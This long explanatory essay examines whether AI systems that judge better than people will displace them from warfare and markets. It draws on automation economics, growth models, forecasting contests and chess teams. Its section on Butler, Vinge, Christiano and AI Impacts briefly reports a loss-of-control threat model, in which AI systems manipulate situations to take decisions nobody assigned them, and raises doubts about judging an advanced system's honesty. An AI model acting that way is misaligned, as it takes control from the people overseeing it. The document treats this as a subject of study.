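# Do machines that outperform people displace them from war and markets?

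## The argument and the premises it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like human commanders and managers, turn observations such as radar returns or share prices into judgements and decisions. The displacement argument predicts that once machines do this better than people, armies and firms led by people will win wars and earn profits less and less often, until such successes are rare. Some proponents call this outcome inevitable.

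The displacement argument is about whether people still lead armies and firms. An army or firm is human-led when people set its aims, make its main decisions, and can change both. The argument overlaps with the better-known debates over automation and unemployment and over autonomous weapons, but it is distinct from them. A firm can dismiss most of its staff while its owners keep control, and a navy can let a gun shoot down incoming missiles by itself while ministers and admirals still choose which wars to fight.

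Here, "signal processing" means the whole process of getting from observation to decision, whether a brain or a machine does it. Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, for work such as filtering a radio or sound signal.

### Five premises

The strongest form of the argument does not require machines to rebel or people to act foolishly. Suppose two rivals have equal forces or equal capital. One hands its decisions to a machine that assesses the situation better and responds faster, so it wins more often than it loses. The other must do the same or be eliminated. A cautious rival might use the same machine but have a person check its decisions. If the machine really is better, though, most of the person's corrections are mistakes, and checking takes time. After enough rounds, the only sides left are those that let machines decide, and no person is in charge even though everyone acted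 sensibly.

That reasoning rests on five premises:

1. Machines surpass people at signal processing.
2. Signal processing decides wars and markets, so that numbers, money, allies and luck seldom outweigh it.
3. Competition removes those who use the worse method, through defeat, bankruptcy or imitation of the winner.
4. A person adds nothing to a better machine.
5. A side whose machines decide is not human-led.

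The conclusion needs all five premises. If people still contribute something the machine lacks, teams that combine people and machines win. If industrial output mainly decides wars, the side with better judgement can lose to the bigger side. If selection pressure is weak, meaning that competition hardly punishes the worse method, human judgement can survive for decades after something better appears, as with a monopolist or an army that fights once in a generation. And if an owner who lets a machine decide still counts as leading, the winners would be human-led even if the other four premises were true. For the outcome to be inevitable, the premises would also have to hold in every kind of war and market, and people would need to have no way of arranging things differently.

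### From Butler to AI Impacts

The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 and signed it "Cellarius". His letter, half satire, treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. He thought machine supremacy "simply a question of time". People would lose their rule but live as horses and dogs do under human masters, well fed and probably better off than before. Butler saw that the main obstacle was that machines could not yet reproduce, and until they could, they would depend on people entirely. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already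 begun.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added rival armies and firms, which Butler had left out. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a state which forbids the advance only hands it to someone else. He reasoned similarly about safety: built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it weaker than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He offered no evidence for either claim beyond the plausibility of the incentives. He was more open about the premise that a person adds nothing, and proposed chess tournaments for teams of a person and a computer to find out whether such a team could play better than the program alone.

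In a 2014 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment, "it becomes increasingly difficult for humans to directly control what happens". AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, quotes this passage. Christiano saw the difficulty as mostly one of scale, and asked the reader to picture a minority of seven billion people trying to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. He allowed that people might keep making every important decision about a company through a growing apparatus of assistants, but he found this less and less plausible as the gap in ability widened. He called the loss of control the most speculative of his three predictions (the others were faster growth and falling wages) and the one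 that coordination was most likely to prevent, so he did not present it as inevitable.

Grace, Young and Hart turned the idea into a five-step argument for AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about existential risk. First, AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions. Second, most decisions where competence matters therefore go to them. Third, they can also take decisions that nobody assigned to them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations. Fourth, if they make most decisions, people lose control of the future. Fifth, that future will be bad by human values. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a four-step version that leaves out the manipulation.

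The displacement argument does not need the AI Impacts argument's conclusion about the whole future, but it does need a reason why decisions go to the more competent party. Both versions skip that reason with a "thus". Grace and Young treat competition and speed as separate arguments. The displacement argument combines them with competence: machines decide better than people, they decide faster than people can follow, and rivalry forces everyone to use them.

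AI Impacts questions whether people would lose control if machines made most decisions. People own software far superior to themselves, and it makes many "decisions" for them, yet they do not seem to lose power as a result. Grace and Young also compare AI systems to companies, which are more competent than any individual. People monitor how trustworthy companies are and make them compete for customers, and they could do the same with AI systems. The example of a child monarch supports the opposite view. Henry VI had all the official power of a king but could hardly use it in his own interest, because his advisers understood so much more than he did. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who has a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it, and asks how the child could tell from interviews which applicant is honest.

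Besides the size of the gap in competence, these examples also differ in whether the person in charge can judge the result. The owner of a route planner can see whether she has arrived, while the child king cannot tell whether the treaty was a good one. Keeping control may therefore depend more on being able to check the machine's results and replace it than on how clever it is.

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, observes that markets and bureaucracies already process more information, and process it faster, than any human mind can, and that their workings are often just as opaque. Societies manage them with auditors, inspectors and judges, and Danzig would supervise machines much as an office supervises junior officials, reviewing them continuously after the first test. If he is right, people have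 remained in charge for centuries while living with institutions that process information better than they do. But Danzig also points out that those controls developed slowly alongside the institutions, and he expects machine intelligence to leave much less time to develop new ones.

### The military version

Soldiers often answer the displacement argument by saying that an experienced commander's intuition picks up things no program can. Gerras and Hill (2024), who both teach at the US Army War College, argue against this answer in *Meat versus Machines*. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules, often very crude ones, and found that the rules matched or beat the experts. They then discuss the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a regular environment, repeated practice in it,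 and quick, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of these conditions, and many of the people who would have learned from their errors die in it.

That people have few real wars to learn from is a good argument against human intuition, but it also applies to machines. Gerras and Hill reply that newer systems need far fewer examples and that a machine can survive its mistakes. Their conclusion is narrower than the displacement argument. They want military research to treat human superiority as a hypothesis to test, and they expressly decline to assume that human judgement is inferior.

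Gerras and Hill go further than the premise that a person adds nothing. They expect that even where people keep some edge, inserting them into an AI-run chain of detection and attack would almost certainly cancel that edge. In the follow-up to their series, Hill and Gerras write, "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose," though they do not say there against whom or at what.

Others base their argument on what rivals will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects armed forces to build AI into critical systems because failing to do so "would mean complete dominance by adversaries". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), in a passage on gradual disempowerment (the thesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them), predicts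 that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators. Both are forecasts of what leaders will believe, and leaders can be wrong about a weapon. The second paper also suggests that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping human control, which would make little sense if the replacement of human operators were certain.

### Where machines already judge better

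Forecasting is the kind of judgement that is easiest to score, and machines have caught up quickly at it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found professional forecasters ahead of AI systems in every comparison up to May, although its team matches covered only the year to mid-2025. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically separate several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and another came second, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, the human forecasts behind the July result date from 2024, as Good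 Judgment objects in *Not So Fast*; it has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same weakness. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten the market price that each received with the question. The Cup runs for four months and does not necessarily attract the world's best. People may keep an edge in forecasting years ahead, though nobody has been able to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds other open areas: what would happen if a government chose one policy over another, what causes what, and how fast AI itself will advance. Some of the machines' strength is also in research rather than judgement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster rates their judgement below that of people, but reckons that they do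 a week of his research in half an hour. So the premise that machines surpass people is close to true for short-range questions that somebody has already framed, and much less certain for the decisions of a general or a chief executive, who must first work out what the question is.

### Three ways of taking part

A task is one piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. After the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, an article in Scientific American argued that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task, because a specialised device has no abilities beyond those the task requires. It predicted that people would keep their value by constantly redefining the tasks. A machine is a substitute for human work if it lowers demand for that work, and a complement if it raises demand. One can follow the other, as when carriages made horses more useful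 for a long time and then engines replaced the horses.

People take part in a war or a business by doing the work, directing it, or owning it and receiving its results. Displacement can mean the loss of any one of these roles, and a small trading operation shows how people could lose one and keep the others. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, put $100,000 into Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. It bets where its AI's estimate differs from the market's, and according to the Hindustan Times the portfolio had gained 6% between June and early September. The company also employs a superforecaster, Tom Liptay. FutureSearch's co-founder Dan Schwarz says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that Liptay knows "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term. If the company let him go, he would lose his role in the work,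 but somebody would still decide how much to stake and on what sort of question, and the gains would still go to the owners.

Suppose such a desk automates further. An employee who approves each bet is in the loop. If the program bets by itself and the employee can only interrupt it, the employee is on the loop. If the program trades all night with nobody approving or watching, people are out of the loop. Military writers use the same scale. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a range from systems that offer options for people to accept or reject to systems that act without anyone authorising the action at the time, and warns that under time pressure oversight may be more formal than meaningful. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes operators moving from in the loop to on it, and then "falling off the loop" because their biology cannot keep up.

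Yet people's position in the loop does not determine who leads. The owners of an unattended trading desk can lower its limits, tell it to stop betting on wars, or sell it. They no longer do the work or make most of the individual decisions, but they still direct the business. The desk stops being human-led only when no person can change its aims, and even then people might receive its profits for years.

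People with machines may win out over people without them. Veniamin Veselovsky, whose company Preseen sells AI forecasts and so has a stake in the claim, told The Straits Times that retail investors may soon be unable to profit on betting exchanges because AI systems will dominate trading there. That would displace many people from a market without ending human leadership in it.

The record of automated jobs comes next, as the longest test of whether being worse at a task pushes people out of work. Contests between machines and human-machine teams then test the premise that a person adds nothing to a machine. Trading, fund management and company management should show whether better signal processing decides markets. Combat tasks that machines have taken over show how far machines surpass people in the field, and the outcomes of wars show whether such an advantage decides who wins. The premise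 about leadership depends on who can still overrule or redirect a machine that makes decisions, and the premise about competition depends on whether rivals can safely hold back.

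## What happens to a job when a machine does its tasks better

Firms usually hand a task to a machine once it does the task better or more cheaply than people. The workers may still keep their jobs, because the rest of the job becomes more valuable or because the cheaper product sells in larger numbers. The displacement argument therefore holds only if people drop out of the work altogether, rather than just losing some tasks.

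### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many economists analyse automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm gives to labour or to capital (machines and software). Automation lets capital do tasks that only labour could do before.

The immediate result is a displacement effect, in which people lose the tasks that machines take over and a smaller share of what the economy produces goes to wages. A productivity effect works the other way. Firms automate to save money, so the product becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do. Over time there may also be a reinstatement effect, as new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Programming computers and maintaining lifts were once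 such tasks.

The three effects add up in a simple way, because total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of output. For small changes:

change in total pay (%) ≈ change in output (%) + change in labour's share (%)

The productivity effect raises the first term on the right. Displacement lowers the second and reinstatement raises it. (In a whole economy, shifts between industries and between labour and capital within them also matter, but usually less.)

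Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each of which accounts for 1% of spending however cheap it becomes. People do 60 of them and so receive 60% of income. If machines take over six of those 60, labour's share drops to 54%, and output has to grow by about 11% to keep total pay where it was. If the machines cost 30% less than the people they replace, output grows by about 2% and total pay falls by roughly 8%. If they cost 90% less, output grows by about 15% and total pay rises by 3%. If six new tasks for people then replace six old ones that machines did, labour's share returns to 60%.

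In the task model, the workers who remain do better when the machine is far superior than when it is slightly superior, as long as people keep enough other tasks. This contradicts a common assumption in the displacement argument, that a larger gap between machine and person is always worse for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the slightly superior kind "so-so" technologies, such as automated telephone menus, which replace staff without saving much.

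For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks slowed to 0.35%. Because nobody records tasks directly, they infer both effects from changes in each industry's wage share, so other causes of a falling wage share, such as growing monopoly power, could distort the estimates. Even so, the later figures suggest that the two effects need not balance. Nothing in the model ensures that new tasks will appear on time or be reserved for people. A machine that learns new work as quickly as a person does could take over a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it.

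### Telephone operators

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who asked the caller for a number and plugged a cable into the right socket. This was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the company that ran most of the network. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the American network. Cities made the change in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare young women in cities that had just switched with those in cities that had not.

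When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The job had employed about 2% of all working women in that age group. Yet women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because secretarial and other office jobs grew, as did jobs in restaurants and other services. But ten years later, the women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have left work altogether or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

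In this case, a machine surpassed people at nearly the whole job. The occupation largely disappeared and the next generation found other work, but the people who had already learned the trade bore losses that total employment figures would not have shown.

Replacing telephone operators also took decades. Inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s, AT&T began to install it in the late 1910s, and the last manual exchanges survived into the 1970s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the operators' place in the business, where they also helped with billing, directory enquiries and faults. AT&T had built its equipment, its prices and its customers' habits around operators, and it had to redesign much of that before the switch was worth buying. Even then, the switch was at first profitable only in large cities.

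### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over part of the bank teller's job, but the number of tellers in the United States still grew, from roughly half a million in 1980 to somewhat more by 2010. American banks began installing the machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 by the 2000s. The economist James Bessen (2015) found in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and accounts to customers they knew.

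Twenty tellers in each of 100 branches make 2,000, while 13 in each of 143 make 1,859, so the new urban branches alone did not quite make up for the smaller staffs. Banks had another reason to expand, because American states and then Congress lifted old restrictions on where they could open branches.

The number of tellers in the US then fell from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had begun to pay bills and deposit cheques by computer and telephone, and banks closed branches. Cash machines had complemented tellers by making branches cheaper to run. Banking apps were no better at counting cash, but they displaced many tellers by making the visit to a branch unnecessary. People who cite tellers as proof that automation creates jobs usually leave out the decline after about 2010, while people who cite them as proof of the opposite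 leave out the forty years before it.

### Horses

Horses come closest to what the displacement argument predicts for people. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840. Railways then took over long-distance haulage, but the number of horses rose because every extra ton of freight needed a wagon to and from the station. By 1920 American farms alone had about 25 million horses and mules, but by 1960 they had only about 3 million.

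The decline in horses and mules was steep by historical standards but lasted forty years. In 1940, American farmers owned about one and a half million tractors but still kept over 14 million horses and mules. A farmer with healthy animals and home-grown oats had little reason to borrow money for a tractor, and early tractors could plough but could not easily weed between rows of growing maize.

In armies the change was just as uneven. The German army used about 2.75 million horses and mules in the Second World War, roughly twice as many as in the First, according to *Horse-Drawn Transport in the German Army* (DiNardo and Bay, 1988). It took more than 600,000 of them into the Soviet Union in 1941. An ordinary infantry division had around 5,000, which pulled its guns and supplies. Lorries had existed for decades and German officers knew they were better, but the army kept using horses because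 Germany did not have enough lorries, rubber or oil.

Horses eventually lost the work because they had little to offer besides muscle and were expensive to feed. Around 1915, they ate the produce of roughly a quarter of American cropland. Once an engine could pull for less than the price of feed, horses were too expensive to use even without wages. They could not retrain or own the machines that replaced them. People differ from horses in all these respects, although the ability to retrain protects them less if machines can learn the next job too. Horses kept their place in leisure, shows and racing, where customers specifically want a horse. These uses accounted for most of the 7.2 million horses that the American Horse Council counted in the United States in 2017, while only about half a million were working animals.

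### Young workers and AI

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known evidence that it displaces workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorts occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could plausibly take over or speed up.

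Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the study shows no general loss of jobs.

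The details fit the task model well. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. To separate substitutes from complements, the study uses records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Anthropic classifies these requests by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly does the task. Where it mostly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI is good at knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and weaker at what people learn from years of practice.

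Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT's release, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that AI can do are largely the jobs that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. When Lambert and Schindler test exposure to AI alone, high exposure goes with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new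 hires by 2025. Exposure to remote work alone gives much the same result. When they test both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. This timing supports the view that remote work contributed to the decline. As the title suggests, the effects of remote work and AI may also be connected, since a job that people have already split into pieces and put online is easier to hand to a machine.

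Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and that neither remote work nor interest rates would predict a decline concentrated in jobs where AI automates tasks. The two teams are also measuring partly different things, since Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of new hires up to 2025, while the payroll study covers everyone employed up to mid-2026. Because the two causes overlap so heavily, small choices in the calculation can change which one appears responsible. A study that recorded which firms adopted AI, and for which tasks, would be more informative than another ranking of occupations, although early adopters also differ from other firms in many ways.

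Unemployment figures so far provide no evidence that AI has raised unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. They thought this might be the first summer in which workplaces used AI enough for an effect to show. Graduate unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who want a job but are not actively looking adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. They found some sign of higher unemployment where remote work is common. Similarly, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), the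 economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

These results do not strictly contradict the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant is missing from the programming payroll but is not unemployed. The telephone operators' successors similarly took other jobs.

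Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports on a study of Germany by the ifo Institute. Full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, between mid-2022 and early 2026. Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%, while in the least exposed ones it fell by 6.4%. The institute sees no broad loss of jobs so far, according to its announcement, *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026). Across the European Union, it found no clear fall in young people's employment up to the end of 2024, though firms hired fewer of them for office and computer support.

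Eurofound, an EU agency, instead classed jobs by how much the people in them actually use AI. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports its finding that 27.7% of newly hired young Europeans went into high-use occupations in 2019, and 30.3% in 2025. Hiring of young people has slowed since 2022, but so has hiring of older workers. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in those jobs, and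 only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace people.

If AI has displaced any workers, they are most likely beginners in a limited range of office jobs, and even there it is uncertain how large a part AI has played. But Ifo's president, Clemens Fuest, warned that firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of skilled staff. Managers have usually learned to judge work by doing it first, so a firm whose managers never did the junior tasks may find it harder to tell whether its machines are doing them well.

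The displacement argument is about machines that do every task in a job better than people. None of these studies tests that, because "exposed" means only that AI can help with or do many of a job's tasks.

### A machine that is better at everything

Economists have an old reply to the worry that people will then have nothing to offer. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. What matters is comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less of one thing to make another. Suppose a machine and a person can both write reports and draw designs:

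| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Reports given up for one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

Suppose a machine is 50 times as fast as a person at writing reports and 100 times as fast at making designs. The person should write reports, where the disadvantage is smaller. In 50 hours, the person writes 100 reports, which frees one hour of machine time for 50 more designs. As long as machine time is limited, leaving the person idle reduces total output.

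Ricardo's principle shows that there is useful work for the person, but not how much it pays. Suppose anyone can rent as much machine time as they like for $1 an hour, and a machine produces a report for one cent and a design for two. In an hour, a person can produce two reports, worth two cents, or half a design, worth one. Nobody will pay the person more than two cents an hour, because a machine can produce the same reports for that amount. Despite having a comparative advantage, the person will starve without other income. Horses also had a comparative advantage in 1950, but their owners sent them to the slaughterhouse because their work was worth less than their feed.

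The result changes when machine time is scarce. Suppose buyers who want designs bid the price of a machine-hour up to $1,000. A machine-written report now costs $10, and the person can earn up to $20 an hour by writing two. In this example, the person's highest possible wage is always one fiftieth of the price of a machine-hour. The German army kept its horses for the same reason. Lorries were better, but the army had too few of them, and it needed those it had for more urgent loads.

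High rents also encourage firms to build more machines, which brings the rents down again. The wage lasts only if something, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, keeps limiting the supply of machines. People may need some of the same scarce things. If firms bid up the price of energy and land to run their machines, a wage of $20 an hour may buy less food and housing than before.

Bottlenecks help people much more. Suppose a building project needs 100 reports, 50 designs and one hour of site inspection, which only a person can do. Machines can produce the reports and designs for $2, at $1 per machine-hour. If the client will pay $200 for the finished project and inspectors are scarce, an inspector can earn up to $198 an hour. When people wrote the reports and drew the designs, the project cost so much that few clients could afford it. The machine has made the inspector's hour more valuable,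 just as cheaper bank branches once made tellers' work more valuable.

But if every former report writer becomes an inspector and there aren't enough projects for them all, competition will push the wage down. And once a machine can inspect the site for $1, the inspector will again earn only what the machine costs. Pay may be at its highest just before that happens, so high pay for the remaining human tasks is poor evidence that people will keep them.

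Some buyers want a person even when a machine performs better. A diner may pay extra for a human waiter, and an audience may prefer a living pianist to a recording with fewer wrong notes. The machine's version cannot undercut the human one because it is a different product. How much work this demand provides depends on how strong it is and who has money to spend. If wages elsewhere have collapsed, the customers will mostly be people who own machines or receive a share of their output.

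Demand for a human to do the work offers little protection to jobs in war and trading. A diner can value a waiter's company, but an attack doesn't gain more ground because a human planned it, and a buyer of shares seldom cares whether a person placed the other order. To remain useful, commanders and fund managers would need to be bottlenecks, doing tasks that the rest of the work still depends on. They might also keep their positions because the law requires a person there, whether or not they are useful.

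### How long human work stays scarce

Growth models put these possibilities together and ask what happens as machines keep improving. The economist Robin Hanson built one of the earliest around 2000. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for total output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories and roads, and M is ordinary computers. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human work and U is work by machines intelligent enough to take a person's place. The computers in M make labour more productive, while the machines in U compete directly with human workers.

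In Hanson's model, nobody builds intelligent machines while computers are expensive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for an intelligent machine to earn back its cost, investors build more of them whenever using computers for labour pays better than using them for other things, so the human wage has to fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, the wage eventually does too, and Hanson notes that it might fall below what a person needs to live.

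Growth speeds up because machines can multiply far faster than people. Using figures Hanson calls conservative, the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to every 18 months. A more gradual version of the model, in which computers take over jobs one after another, produces the same pattern of rising and then falling wages. Even then, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. This assumes halving computer prices, 22% annual growth in output per person, and an advantage for people over computers that is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in one a quarter of the way up.

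Hanson thus explains how the same process could produce two centuries of rising wages and a later collapse. If his model is right, past wage growth is weak evidence against displacement. But Hanson says that he has not considered new kinds of jobs, which balanced displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures for 1947 to 1987. To argue that such fast growth was plausible, he extrapolated from economic history. His median forecast was that the economy would shift to doubling every year or two around 2025, but this has not happened.

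The outcome changes a great deal if people insist on some human services. When Hanson assumes that jobs providing these services keep the human contribution α at 0.05, down from 0.25, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with it.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model how wages depend on how complex human tasks can get. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a person can.) They assume that machines automate simpler tasks first and then move on to more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people never run out of work and wages can rise forever. If human ability has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start to fall even before that if automation releases workers faster than new capital is built to employ them. A bottleneck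 in production helps workers only when labor is the scarce input. If growth is limited by scarce resources such as minerals, wages fall further because the owners of those resources collect the gains.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, examines the end state in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as some kinds of art or hospitality, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may still do supplementary work, and their wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This is the same ceiling as in the example of reports and designs, but it need not be as low as two cents, because computing power that has other valuable uses is expensive. Output keeps growing with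 the supply of computers while the number of people does not, so the share of income going to wages approaches zero. The title refers to the result that total output would hardly change if everyone stopped working.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, focus more on how slowly an economy might get there. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so a weak link holds back the rest. Suppose machines and people each do half the tasks, and doing one task better is a poor substitute for doing another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Even if the machines become infinitely productive, output only doubles. Wages quadruple, because people's share of that doubled output rises from half to all of it.

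Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the history of American automation. It predicts that growth will accelerate, but that output will be only about 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Hanson's economy, by contrast, doubles every 18 months. Jones and Tonetti's gains are smaller mainly because people, who improve slowly, still do some of the essential tasks. Their forecast therefore depends on automation continuing at roughly its historical pace. If machines learned the remaining tasks within a few years, these weak links would disappear, and past automation would be a poor guide to future growth.

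The four models agree that people do well while the economy needs tasks that machines cannot do. Once no such tasks are left, wages fall towards the cost of machine work, except in services where buyers want a person. They disagree about how long the first stage lasts and whether it ever ends. For the coming decades, the historical record supports Jones and Tonetti, since operators, tellers and horses all took far longer to replace than the quality of the machines alone would have suggested. For the limit case, Restrepo's reasoning is hard to reject unless computing power is scarce or buyers continue to want human service.

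Even then people can take part as owners. Hanson notes that human incomes could rise rapidly while wages collapse, provided that people keep a constant fraction of the capital. Directing, or choosing what a firm or an army should do, is harder to place in these models, which either count it as one of the tasks or leave it out. If machines cannot direct well, directing becomes the most valuable bottleneck. If it is a task like any other, a human manager is worth what a machine that does the same work costs, and has negative value if the manager makes the machine's decisions worse.

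## Whether a person improves on a better machine

To find out whether a manager improves a machine's decisions, one has to compare the two together with the machine alone. Many studies measure something easier, namely whether a person does better with a machine than without one. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, calls the easier test augmentation and the harder one synergy. If P is performance, H the human and A the artificial system, then:

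Augmentation: P(H + A) > P(H)

Synergy: P(H + A) > the larger of P(H) and P(A)

A weak player who copies every move from a strong program plays better than they would alone, which counts as augmentation, but the program would play just as well without them. The premise that a person adds nothing to a better machine is about synergy, where the two together outperform the machine alone. Chess has tested that premise for longer than any other field.

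### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, narrowly beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a chess program. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With the programs they drew 3–3, because Kasparov's advantage had been in calculating tactics, which the programs now did for both players.

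In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed people, programs and any combination of them. To see how odd the result was, one needs the Elo rating, which chess players use to predict scores. Against an opponent whose rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9%. A gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about 1%, which amounts to two draws in a hundred games. At 1,000 points the expected score is 0.3%.

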